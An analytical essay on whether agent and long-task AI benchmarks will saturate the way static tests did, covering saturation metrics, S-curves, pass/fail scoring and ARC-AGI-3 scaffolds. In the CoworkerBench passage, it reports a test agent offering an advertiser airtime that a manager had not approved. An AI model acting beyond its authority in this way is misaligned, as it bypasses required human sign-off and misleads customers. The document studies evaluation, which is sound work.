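# Will Benchmarks of Long Tasks and Real-World Deployment Saturate as Static Tests Did?

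## The question and the argument from past benchmarks

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. For years, most well-known benchmarks were written tests, and AI systems went from poor to nearly perfect scores on one after another. A benchmark has saturated when the best models all score so close to the highest attainable mark that researchers can no longer use it to tell them apart.

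Benchmark builders have since moved towards tasks that look more like work, such as repairing software, spending a day as an employee of a simulated company, or completing a job that a customer once paid a freelancer to do. Will these benchmarks saturate too? If they do, will AI then be doing the work? These are separate questions, though people often treat them as one, and evidence on the first is much easier to collect.

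### From an exam question to a customer's job

A static test is a benchmark of self-contained questions, each answered once. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, describes such tests as having a fixed input, a single evaluation of the output, and an environment that the model's actions do not change.

The Winograd schema is about as simple as an exam question gets. One example is "The trophy would not fit in the suitcase because it was too big. What was too big?" The answer is the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", the answer is the suitcase. Grammar alone does not determine the answer, so a machine needs some knowledge of trophies and suitcases, or something that does the same job. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is a hard test in the same format. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at the research group Epoch AI, recalled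 on its podcast that experts tried one another's questions, which showed that the chemistry questions were hard for physicists. As with the Winograd schema, the model reads some text and gives an answer, and a wrong answer does no damage.

An agent is an AI model that acts in a loop. It runs a command or sends a message, sees the result, and picks its next action, until it stops or someone stops it. A language model only produces text, so to act it needs a scaffold, the software that supplies tools, memory and instructions. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of research on agents, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) report that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better scaffold. An agent's score therefore depends on both the model and the scaffold, and part of any rise may come from the scaffold.

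*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 problems from 12 popular open-source Python projects. In each problem, a user has reported a bug or requested a feature, in 195 words on average. The model receives that report and the project's whole codebase, which averages 438,000 lines, and must write a patch. A program then applies the patch and runs the project's tests. At least one of these tests failed before the human programmer's fix and passed after it, and dozens more usually check that nothing else has broken. The human fix changed about 33 lines on average, so much of the difficulty is in finding which lines to change. In the original experiments, the models wrote the patch in one go, using files that a search program had selected. Agents can open files and run code themselves, so the same problems can serve as something close to an exam or as a test of action.

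A long-horizon task has many dependent steps and would take a skilled person hours, days or more. Chen and colleagues distinguish this property of the task from two things people confuse with it: how much text a model can take in at once, and what a system remembers between sessions. A model that can take in only a little text at once can still work through a long task if a scaffold summarizes the work along the way, though the summaries may omit a detail that matters later.

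*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) places the agent in a simulated organization where other language models play its colleagues. In one task the agent is the programming director of a television station on a day when a network broadcast displaces a local show. It has to correct the listings, send the new schedule to the department that places advertisements, and keep the newsroom informed. An advertiser has also lost its airtime. Under its contract, which is in the agent's files, nobody may offer it a replacement slot until the sales manager has agreed in writing.

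*ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) simulates a nine-hour workday with 15 colleagues and a company handbook. The day counts as solved only if the agent meets every required responsibility and takes no prohibited action, so one mistake can fail the whole day, whereas a wrong answer on an exam loses only one mark.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on jobs that real customers paid for. The researchers bought most of its 240 projects from freelancers who had already done the work. One client wanted five short animations to market a pair of earbuds, showing the silicone tips, the replaceable battery stem and the charging case, along with 3D models of the earbuds and case. The agent gets the brief and a few images. Human graders compare its files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept them. The researchers first tried detailed marking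 schemes, but found that work could satisfy them and still fall short of professional standards.

Even this benchmark does not test deployment, which means using a system on real work, where mistakes have consequences and nobody chose the tasks for testing. Mazeika and colleagues left out jobs that need a conversation with the client, jobs that need a team, and jobs whose results take time to show, such as getting a website to rank higher in search engines. These exclusions make sense because a benchmark has to be repeatable, but a real earbuds client might well ask for changes after seeing the first version.

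### Five premises

The case for expecting the newer benchmarks to go the way of the exams rests on five premises.

1. Static tests have shared one course: from near chance to the ceiling, the highest score attainable in practice, within a few years.
2. Benchmarks of multi-step action have so far done the same.
3. Longer tasks are harder on the same scale as shorter ones, and scores rise from a largely shared ability.
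4. The training that raised scores on static tests also works where success is slow, costly or disputed to check.
5. Success on the benchmark carries over to deployment.

Premise 1 is a claim about past benchmarks, which are more alike than their subjects suggest. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes them as text only, easy to grade, and solvable by human experts in several hours. It declares this design obsolete, with GPQA as the main example, and proposes that builders give up at least one of these features by adding pictures, lengthening the tasks, accepting outputs that are hard to grade, or setting problems that no human has solved. With any of these changes, the record of past benchmarks might no longer be a guide to what happens to new ones.

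Premise 2 extends the record from question-answering benchmarks to agent benchmarks. It could be true and still be misleading about long tasks, because only agent benchmarks that are at least a few years old have much of a history, and the older ones tend to have shorter tasks.

The argument's extrapolation depends on premise 3. If a forty-hour task is harder than a four-hour one only in the way that a hard exam question is harder than an easy one, then steady progress will eventually reach it, and it makes sense to plot models by their time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a stated probability. But if long tasks also require a distinct ability, such as noticing days later that an early decision was a mistake, then progress on short tasks tells us much less about long ones. Falling scores on longer tasks cannot show which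 of these is true. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) points out that "long horizon" can refer to several quantities, which often rise together in naturally collected tasks, so a lower success rate on longer tasks does not identify its cause.

Premise 4 concerns how models learn. A machine can quickly check success on a verifiable task, such as whether a patch passes its tests, so a developer can let a model attempt thousands of these tasks and reinforce whatever worked. Establishing success on a judgment task takes an expert or a long wait. Three graders voted on each project in the Remote Labor Index, and each took 11.4 minutes on average to compare an agent's work with a freelancer's. At that rate, grading a thousand attempts at the earbuds project would take people about 570 hours, even though they can judge that project on the spot. Another model could do the grading, but the grades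 would be only as good as that model's judgment. Long tasks are also harder to learn from because a single pass or fail at the end carries little information about which of the many steps went wrong. Chen and colleagues find that researchers throughout the field are responding by creating signals for individual steps. Premise 4 depends in large part on whether those signals track good work or only what their designers took for progress.

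Premise 5 is about performance outside the test. In Burnham's modest version, from the Epoch AI podcast, a model that does well on a benchmark without cheating will also do well on qualitatively similar tasks. Tom Adamczewski, an engineer who builds benchmarks at Epoch AI, accepts this but asks what counts as similar. Nobody has a rule for deciding, and in practice people apply the word too broadly.

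### The weak conclusion and the strong one

Premises 1 to 4 support a weak conclusion, that the benchmarks of long planning, original work and real-world tasks will saturate. The strong conclusion, that AI will then do the work these benchmarks stand for, also needs premise 5. Neither conclusion follows with certainty. If premises 1 to 4 were all true, saturation would be likely, and if one were false, there would be less reason to expect it, but it could still happen.

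The weak conclusion may also require less than the list suggests. Benchmark builders prefer tasks they can grade, so they tend to leave out work that is slow to judge or that people would judge differently before anyone runs a model on it, as happened with the search-engine jobs. Existing benchmarks could therefore all saturate while premise 4 stays largely untested.

The television station example shows how one of the two conclusions can be true while the other is false. The station's managers might test an agent on a hundred past days of schedule changes, marking the listings, the revised schedules and the emails. The agent scores near the maximum, and they give it the job. When a network broadcast displaces a show, the agent corrects the listings, tells everyone who needs to know, and sends the advertiser a courteous email offering a replacement slot that the sales manager has not approved.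 The strongest agent that Barres and colleagues tested made this mistake in their simulation, though it did the rest of the work correctly, and the advertiser's reply treated the slot as available. The managers' benchmark has saturated, but the station has a customer expecting airtime that it may not be able to deliver. Barres and colleagues quote Garicano's line "the task is not the job" to make this point.

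The managers had a bad benchmark and should have tested for approvals, as CoworkerBench does. But the argument still needs premise 5 for CoworkerBench, because its advertiser is a language model that cannot take its business elsewhere. A more realistic test narrows the gap between the test and real work but never eliminates it.

Something like this has already happened with GDPval, a benchmark of professional tasks from many occupations that OpenAI presented as a kind of leading indicator of automation. On the Epoch AI podcast, Burnham described it as close to saturated, while Adamczewski observed that productivity statistics did not seem to show a matching change. Burnham thought nobody should have expected one, because office work is much less tidy than the benchmark's tasks, which come with the documents they need and usually require only another document in return.

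The two also disagree about the Winograd schemas. Burnham recalls that a good score on them was once listed among the signs that general AI had arrived. Models reached that score, and little changed right away. Adamczewski thinks that little would have come of it if AI had stopped improving there. Burnham thinks that a computer people can talk to was already a large economic event, whose effects would have taken time to appear. Burnham may well be right, but the strong conclusion then becomes a claim about years of adoption after models reach the benchmark's ceiling, when the benchmark can no longer measure progress.

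### Who argues for extrapolation and who against

Most of the people who have written on this defend or attack a single premise.

Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, comes closest to endorsing the whole argument. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that after AI failed every task in a trial on Ho's own job, Ho forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. Mazeika and colleagues defend premise 5 by contrasting AI with the pocket calculator. The calculator could not do the jobs that human calculators took up next, but an AI able to do all current remote work without overfitting would probably have the general skills to learn new jobs as they arose. They weaken this defence by conceding that an AI with a perfect score on their own index might still do worse than people at the kinds of work they left out.

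On the other side, Hong and colleagues say the gap between scores and economic impact exists because benchmarks measure progress against earlier AI instead of against people and favour what is easy to grade, and because developers sometimes train for them, as schools teach to the SAT. Chen and colleagues doubt premise 3. They argue that the main obstacle to lasting deployment is the gap between what a model can do in one step and what a system can reliably finish over many. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) also questions premise 3 by examining whether agents fail in different ways, and not just more often, as tasks get longer. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) questions the shared ability, since scores on static tests of long reading correlated only weakly with performance as agents across ten models.

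There are two objections to premise 5. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study of the agent benchmark CORE-Bench, argues that accuracy alone leaves out factors that deployment decisions depend on, such as reliability, cost and how well people work with the agent. Barres and colleagues suspect that agents may not get any better at one part of office work, keeping information confidential, as their general capability improves.

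Adamczewski, an engineer, holds views that support both sides. Asked on the Epoch AI podcast about programs of around a hundred thousand lines, Adamczewski guessed that models with enough computation could rebuild them without seeing the source code, as long as the specification was precise. But Adamczewski also suspects that long, real-world work involves something that no benchmark will quite capture.

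## What it means for a benchmark to saturate

AI companies use the word "saturated" loosely, so checking premise 1, that scores on static tests rose rapidly to the ceiling, requires a precise definition. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic considered GPQA Diamond, the 198 hardest GPQA questions, saturated when its model Claude Fable 5 scored 94%. OpenAI likewise treats a high score as enough in its announcement *GPT-6 Astra*, which calls the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems from Epoch AI, saturated because the new model scored 98%.

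Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, also require the best models to score too close together to separate statistically. If the models tie well below the ceiling, the benchmark has stagnated instead. The distinction matters to a forecaster because stagnation can end. In slides on the study, Akhtar and Reuel cite the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as a case where a later advance in model design ended the stagnation.

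Akhtar and colleagues leave human performance out of their definition because human baselines are often missing or inconsistent, and because models can still differ after they have all overtaken people. On GPQA Diamond, scores kept rising after models were well past human experts. Experts with PhDs score 65%, according to *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a page from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs benchmarks independently. Grok 4 scored 87% in July 2025, according to Epoch AI, and the best score has since risen by another nine points.

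Saturation also doesn't always mean that AI has solved the task. Akhtar and colleagues accept that inference only when the benchmark was valid to begin with, and some benchmarks are not. MMMU-Pro is supposed to test whether models understand images, but a researcher who blogs as shash42 points out in *What does your benchmark actually measure?* that a model can answer at least half of its questions without seeing the image. A model could score well on such a test by being good at guessing which option looks out of place.

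### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues measure how closely the top models are tied. They start with the uncertainty of a single score s, written as a fraction, on a test of n questions:

SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / √n )

They divide by the square root of n, which they call the effective sample size, rather than by n as an ordinary standard error would. They do this because their benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand. Dividing by n would make the uncertainty on the largest tests so small that those tests would hardly ever count as saturated.

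They then compare the best score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅. The gap between them has its own standard error, which combines the two uncertainties. Dividing the gap by that error gives the normalised range R, and R gives the index:

SE(gap) = √( SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)² )

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE(gap)

index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 when the first and fifth models tie, and it falls towards 0 as the gap between their scores grows relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues label values of 0.7 or more as high saturation and values of 0.9 or more as very high.

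Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, the best model scores 92% and the fifth best scores 89%. The effective sample size is about 31.6, and the standard error of the gap is 7.4 percentage points. R is the 3-point gap divided by 7.4, or 0.41, and the index is about 0.85. Most people would agree that this test is close to saturated.

Now suppose the scores are 20% and 17%. The standard error rises to 9.8 points because scores nearer 50% are noisier. R then falls to 0.31, and the index is about 0.91. This test is more saturated than the other one by the index, although the best model gets four out of five questions wrong.

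The index alone cannot distinguish saturation from stagnation, so anyone using it has to look at the scores as well. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, but their method does little to fix it. Because nobody knows the true ceiling of most tests, they use the best score so far instead, which automatically puts the top model at the ceiling. In their data, LiveBench, a test with regularly refreshed questions, has an index of 0.99 although the leaders score about 79%, and they describe it as stagnant.

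The square root also makes a large difference. With the ordinary standard error, the gap between 92% and 89% is 2.3 standard errors wide, so by a conventional test the best model is significantly better than the fifth. The index would drop from 0.85 to about 0.005. When Akhtar and colleagues made this change across their whole sample, the benchmarks stayed in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% of them kept the same label. The ordering is therefore fairly trustworthy, but the number of "highly saturated" benchmarks depends heavily on a choice that could reasonably have been made differently.

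### What sixty benchmarks show

Akhtar and colleagues built their sample from 61 model reports and similar documents that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They found 190 benchmarks mentioned in these documents. They kept the text-only ones that had clear scoring and a usable leaderboard and appeared in at least five reports, then added a few to fill gaps, such as tests in several languages. This left 60 benchmarks, of which 29 had high or very high saturation.

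Age and number of questions predicted saturation most consistently, with older benchmarks more saturated and larger ones less so. The difference by age was modest: 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, against 54.5% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant on its own, though age still predicted saturation in a regression that included the other properties. The effect of size is partly built into the index, because the formula includes the number of questions. For example, scores of 92% and 89% give an index of 0.95 on a test of 100 questions and 0.59 on a test of 10,000.

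Two popular safeguards against saturation made no visible difference. Benchmarks with private questions were about as saturated as public ones, and tests that require a written answer resisted saturation no better than multiple-choice tests. The comparison of answer formats is a fair one, with 31 benchmarks against 28, but only four benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a useful effect from privacy. Tests written by experts did seem to last longer than others of similar age.

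This supports premise 1 less strongly than "nearly half of benchmarks are saturated" suggests. Premise 1 is about how scores rise, but the study measures whether the top models' scores are too close to tell apart. By that measure, almost half of the benchmarks over five years old had not saturated. Models may still do well on those benchmarks, because a large test can separate models that all score above 90%, and many leaderboards leave out the newest models. The sample also leans towards tests that developers chose to report, and developers probably prefer tests that show progress.

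The study provides even less evidence on premise 2. Only four of its 60 benchmarks test agents: SWE-bench, a customer-service simulation called τ-Bench, and two versions of Terminal-Bench, which consists of tasks on a computer's command line.

### From release to the ceiling

Dated scores are better evidence of how performance improved. Most of the months below are upper limits, because a model may have passed the mark before the earliest result listed.

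| Test | Released | Months to 50% | Months to 90% | Latest best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | November 2023 | at most 10 | at most 25 | 96.4% (October 2026) |
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | November 2024 | at most 17 | about 22 | 98% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | 15 to 19 | not reached | 55.5% (August 2026) |

GPQA's path to saturation is the best documented. GPT-4 scored 39% in the original paper. Epoch AI lists 47% for Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and 60% for o1-mini that September, and There's AI For That's *GPQA Diamond* lists 93.2% for GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025. Google's Gemini 4 Argon currently leads Epoch AI's runs, collected in LLM Reference's *GPQA*, with 96.4%. The fifth-placed model has 95.4%, a difference of two questions. The saturation index for these scores is about 0.98, so GPQA Diamond meets both parts of the definition, with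 the leading models tied and their scores near the maximum.

FrontierMath, first released in November 2024, was supposed to stay difficult for a long time. The table counts its months from that release. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 still scored below 10% on the hardest tier, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. GPT-5.5, released in April, scored about 75%. Claude Fable 5 then scored 88%, and GPT-6 Astra reached 98% by around the end of August.

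Humanity's Last Exam has not yet saturated. More than 1,000 contributors wrote its 2,500 questions, and its creators meant it to be the final academic exam of its kind. The newsletter Understanding AI gives 13.4% as the best score at release and 44.7% as the best in spring 2026. Leaderboards can differ widely on the same test, however, and LLM Stats' *Humanity's Last Exam* already listed Claude Opus 4.6 at 53.1% by about April. In August, Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, which covers only the text questions, ranked Claude Fable 5 first at 55.5%. That was before this autumn's models, so the current best may well be higher.

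MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 academic subjects from September 2020, took longer. *Humanity's Last Exam*, which introduced the test of that name in January 2025, gives as a reason for it that models already scored above 90% on MMLU, so the climb took at most 52 months. sourc-dev's *Highest Benchmark* lists 92.3%, by OpenAI's o1, as the highest MMLU score and 89.8% as the score of the average human expert. MMLU-Pro, a harder version from 2024 with ten options per question, took less time. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 90.1% on it, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article on Artificial Analysis' decision to replace three saturated tests in its overall index.

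So premise 1 largely holds for the best-known static tests. Epoch AI writes in an introduction to its capabilities index that benchmarks usually saturate in one to three years. These cases roughly fit that range, though MMLU took longer. Humanity's Last Exam, at 55%, has not saturated yet but could still fit the pattern.

### Why scores follow an S-curve

These climbs all started fast and then slowed. Scores on GPQA Diamond rose by 40 points in the 16 months to July 2025 and by nine in the 15 months after that. Steady progress in science would produce the same curve, so the smaller gain doesn't show that progress slowed.

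We can place every question and every model on one scale, so that each question has a difficulty and each model an ability. In the simplest version, a model answers every question below its ability correctly and misses every question above it. Its score is the share of questions whose difficulty is below its ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) places whole benchmarks and models on a similar scale, which makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test.

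Most tests have a few easy questions, a few very hard ones, and many of medium difficulty. Suppose models' ability grows by the same amount each month. The score rises slowly at first, while the models can pass only the easy questions, then quickly as they reach the medium ones. When only the hardest questions remain, the score levels off, even though ability is still growing at the same rate.

The more a test's questions vary in difficulty, the longer its scores take to rise. If difficulties follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ and ability grows by g per month, the score goes from 10% to 90% in about 2.56 × σ/g months. At the same rate of improvement, this takes about 15 months if σ equals six months of progress and almost four years if σ equals 18 months of progress.

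On real tests, a model has some chance of solving questions slightly above its level, which makes scores rise more gradually, and guessing alone yields about 25% on a four-option test. But the speed at which a score rises still depends on the test as well as on the models. Scores on FrontierMath's hardest tier may have jumped partly because its problems are similar in difficulty, so models began to solve them at about the same time. Humanity's Last Exam covers dozens of subjects and probably has a wider range of difficulty, which would help to explain why its scores have risen more slowly. Scores should rise even more slowly on a benchmark that mixes ten-minute tasks with ten-week ones.

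A test is uninformative when scores are near the bottom or top of its range. As Ho and colleagues point out, a bad model and a terrible one both score 0%, so scores can stay near zero for years while models improve. Near the top, the easy questions no longer distinguish between models, and comparisons depend on fewer and fewer items. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe this as a loss of validity with age, in which the score is still calculated correctly but carries less information than it used to.

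### Ties on pass/fail benchmarks

The S-curve explains why models tie near the ceiling. Agents often tie at much lower scores, and *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) traces much of this to the scoring. Most agent benchmarks record only whether each run passed or failed. Dong and colleagues used published runs from eight benchmarks to count the statistically distinct groups, or tiers, among the top ten models.

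Dong and colleagues' clearest case is ALE-Bench, a set of 40 programming contests that award more points for better solutions. The top ten models form three tiers when ranked by contest score. The researchers then scored the same runs as pass or fail, with the median human contestant's score as the passing mark. Five models passed 39 of the 40 contests, and the top ten formed a single tier. Nearly half of all runs had beaten the median human, some by a lot, and pass/fail scoring discards that margin.

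A harder passing standard can help a saturated benchmark separate newer models, but any single standard separates only models that perform near it. When Dong and colleagues required models to beat the contest winner, the newer models separated into two tiers, but 89% of the earlier models scored zero on every contest.

They propose graded credit instead. A run that fails a basic check scores 0. For the rest, let J be the quantity the task is about, such as a speedup, with a baseline value and a reference value from a human or an expert solution:

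score = log(J / J_baseline) / log(J_reference / J_baseline), kept between 0 and 3

If an expert doubled a program's speed, an agent that matches the expert scores 1, one that quadruples the speed scores 2, and one that increases it at least eightfold scores 3. On ALE-Bench, this scoring restores the three tiers.

Programs that pass the same test can differ greatly in speed. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent must speed up a database query. The test measures the running time, compares it with a threshold, and then discards the measurement. Dong and colleagues reran 13 tasks of this kind and kept the measurements. On a task about optimizing an investment portfolio, three models passed every time, but one typically made the program 10.9 times as fast, while the other two typically made it only 1.3 times as fast.

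This remedy applies to few tasks, though. Only 18 of the 89 tasks in that version of Terminal-Bench measure such a quantity, and Dong and colleagues found none in a sample of 30 from SWE-bench Verified, a 500-problem subset of SWE-bench. Where pass/fail scoring still separated the leaders, as it did on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, graded credit separated them slightly less well.

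SWE-bench Verified has a different problem, which is that its tests aren't accurate enough to rank the leading agents. In September 2026 the top ten all scored between 76% and 80%, and no two of them differed significantly. When other researchers wrote stricter tests, 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches failed them, while neighbours on the leaderboard typically differ by less than half a point. Liu, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, found that the leading agents all solve the same 285 problems and all fail the same 51. They also found that changing the scaffold could move a single model's score by up to 29.8 points, more than the range of scores in the top thirty.

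Together, the top ten agents solve 91% of the problems, so an agent that combined their strengths would comfortably beat each of them. That suggests stagnation rather than saturation. But OpenAI has reported, as Akhtar and colleagues note, that some of the tests reject correct patches, so the real ceiling is below 100% by an unknown amount. Anyone forecasting from benchmarks should treat a tie among the top models as a fact about the measurement until someone has checked how many tasks are left to solve.

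### Tasks that current models just fail

The way people build benchmarks also biases the record of rising scores. A new benchmark on which models already do well attracts little interest, so builders look for tasks that models fail. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that frontier models score between 0.1% and 10% at launch, and considers a benchmark dead if the best model starts at 80%. It also cites advice from Ofir Press, one of SWE-bench's creators, to aim for "-200%", meaning questions so hard that models could improve threefold and still score zero. Konwinski (2024), in *AI benchmarks should be like unit tests*, praised SWE-bench for its difficulty when the top score was 12.5%. Programmers often write a test before the code that will pass it, and Konwinski wanted benchmarks to give researchers the same kind of target.

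Running a good model on a pool of candidate tasks and keeping only the ones it fails can produce a misleadingly low starting score. In shash42's example, the model solves 70% of the pool and the builder keeps the other 30%, so the model scores 0% on the benchmark at launch. If the model's failures were pure bad luck, a second model that is no better would be expected to score 70% on the same tasks.

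Failures are never pure luck, as shash42 acknowledges, but even some luck can create an appearance of progress. Suppose that 20 of 100 candidate tasks are beyond every current model, and that each model has a seven-in-eight chance of solving each of the other 80. A model will solve about 70 tasks. The benchmark's builder keeps the 30 it failed, which are the 20 impossible tasks and ten it missed by chance. A second model of equal ability then solves about nine of those ten, so the leaderboard shows a jump from 0% to about 29% with no gain in ability.

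This can exaggerate the early part of a climb, but not the rest. In the example, the 20 impossible tasks stay unsolved until models improve, and better luck than GPT-4's can't explain a score of 96% on GPQA Diamond. Selection may have a more lasting effect by narrowing the spread of difficulty. If a builder collects only tasks just beyond current models, the difficulties are close together (σ is small), and the score rises quickly once models reach that level. This probably accounts for some of the speed at which benchmark scores have risen.

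Selection also limits which tasks have a track record. A task that no model will manage for twenty years makes a poor benchmark, because every model scores zero and researchers learn nothing from it. Researchers mostly adopted and remember tests on which success turned out to be fairly close. FrontierMath is some evidence against giving this effect too much weight, since its builders aimed well beyond the models of 2024 and its hardest tier still fell in under two years. But a computer can check the answers to its problems, so its fall is a poor guide to progress on work that is slow to judge.

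Benchmark makers are unlikely to run out of material. On Epoch AI's podcast, Greg Burnham suggested choosing something you would like an AI system to do and spending half a day trying to get it done. If the system still fails, you have a benchmark. As long as people can find such tasks, there will be new benchmarks with scores near zero, however many old ones have saturated.

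## How fast agent benchmarks have risen so far

Premise 2 is that benchmarks of multi-step action have followed the same course as the exams. This is easiest to check on benchmarks that a program grades inside a closed environment, such as a copy of a codebase, a simulated desktop or a puzzle game. The premise is also most likely to hold for these benchmarks, because developers can most easily train models on such tasks.

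As with the static tests, most of the months below are upper limits.

| Test | Released | Best at release | Latest best score | Months to 50% | Months to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | April 2024 | 12% | 85.4% (June 2026) | at most 17 | not reached |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | 33% | 95.5% (June 2026) | about 4 | at most 21 |
| Terminal-Bench | May 2025 | versions differ | 88% on version 2.1 (June 2026), 57.9% on version 4.0 (September 2026) | versions differ | not reached |
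| τ²-Bench, telecom tasks | June 2025 | 49% | 97% (August 2025) | at most 2 | 2 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard scaffold | March 2026 | 0.5% | 79% (November 2026) | at most 6 | not reached |
| ARC-AGI-3, adapted scaffold | March 2026 | none | 100% (November 2026) | at most 6 | at most 6 |
| EdgeBench | July 2026 | 51.3 out of 100 | 51.3 (July 2026) | at release | not reached |
| MirrorCode | 2026 | no overall score | no overall score | | |

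OSWorld tests whether an agent can complete tasks in ordinary programs on a computer desktop. Its latest figure is for OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version. τ²-Bench tests how well an agent handles customer-service requests using a company's software tools. OpenAI's GPT-5 reached 97% on the telecom tasks two months after their release, and *Behold Mythos!* ranked Claude Fable 5 first in June 2026, when scores had little room left to rise.

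The June figures for the other three tests come from R&D World (2026), which collected them from the documents that developers publish with their models. All three belong to Anthropic's Claude Mythos models. The 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified is well above the 76% to 80% that the top ten agents scored on the benchmark's leaderboard in September, probably because Anthropic ran its own model in its own scaffold, while the leaderboard ranks agents that various teams submitted. Digital Applied (2026), a marketing blog and not a strong source, counts 99 of the 100 scores on another widely quoted list as self-reported. It also reports a 17.3-point gap between a developer's own score and a standardized one on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor.

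The table gives no months for Terminal-Bench because its tasks have changed from version to version. Claude Fable 5 scored 84.3% on version 2.1 but 44.5% on version 4.0, according to OpenAI. Comparing scores without checking the version would wrongly suggest that the models had got worse.

### ARC-AGI-3

The steepest rise in the table is on a set of video games without instructions. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) describes them as turn-based puzzles on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player has at most five keys and an undo button, can click on a cell, and must work out what the keys do and how to win. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. The designers left out letters, numbers and familiar symbols so that knowledge of the world would help little. Most games take a person a few minutes.

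The foundation also tried to keep the games different from one another. Two games were probably too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions.

Finishing a level isn't enough for full marks. *Schema* (2026), a paper on a scaffold for these games, explains that the score depends on how many actions the agent takes compared with a person playing for the first time. An agent that needs more actions than the human baseline gets only the square of the ratio:

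level score = (human actions / agent's actions)²

An agent that needs three times as many actions as the baseline therefore gets 11% for that level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels also count for more. This scoring method gives weak agents very low scores, which partly explains the score of under 1% in March. It also makes the later rise look steeper than a count of finished levels would.

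ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A typical person would not score 100%, because many people fail to finish a level, and half of those who finish need more actions than the median. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48%.

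There are 25 public games, 55 that the organizers use for official scores, and another 55 for a competition. These are official results:

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard scaffold | Adapted scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best at launch | March | 0.5% | none |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | none |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |
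| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the launch score, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports the jump to 30.2%, two weeks after GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Mowshowitz reports the 79% in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) and quotes ARC Prize's 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra in another post. The 97.7% and 100% are from ARC Prize's *Results*, which doesn't label the scaffolds, but a score so far above 79% presumably comes from the adapted scaffold.

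With the adapted scaffold, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI systems could finish the games. It describes an almost binary pattern, in which a frontier model plays about as efficiently as a person once it has worked out a game's rules. The model's score on that game then goes from almost no points to almost all of them, which helps explain why benchmark scores rose so fast.

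### What the scaffold changed

The two columns differ mostly in what the model can remember. In the standard scaffold, the model keeps its visible notes from one move to the next but loses the private reasoning that led to them. OpenAI compared this to working out the game afresh at every move. The standard scaffold also drops the oldest messages once the record of play passes 175,000 characters. The adapted scaffold keeps the reasoning and summarizes the record when it gets too long.

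When OpenAI turned on these two settings in July, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model produced about a sixth as much text. The effect was larger for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 96.7% in the adapted scaffold with its reasoning effort set to "none", against 62.7% in the standard scaffold at maximum effort. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* uses Astra's two scores to criticize the comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which many outlets, including TNW, had printed even though the two models had used different scaffolds.

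The scaffold explains only part of the gains. Both the model and its memory had to be good enough to reach high scores. Within the standard scaffold, the best score rose from 0.5% to 79% in eight months. Sol scored 38.3% with the two new settings, far below Astra's 99.9%, though on different games.

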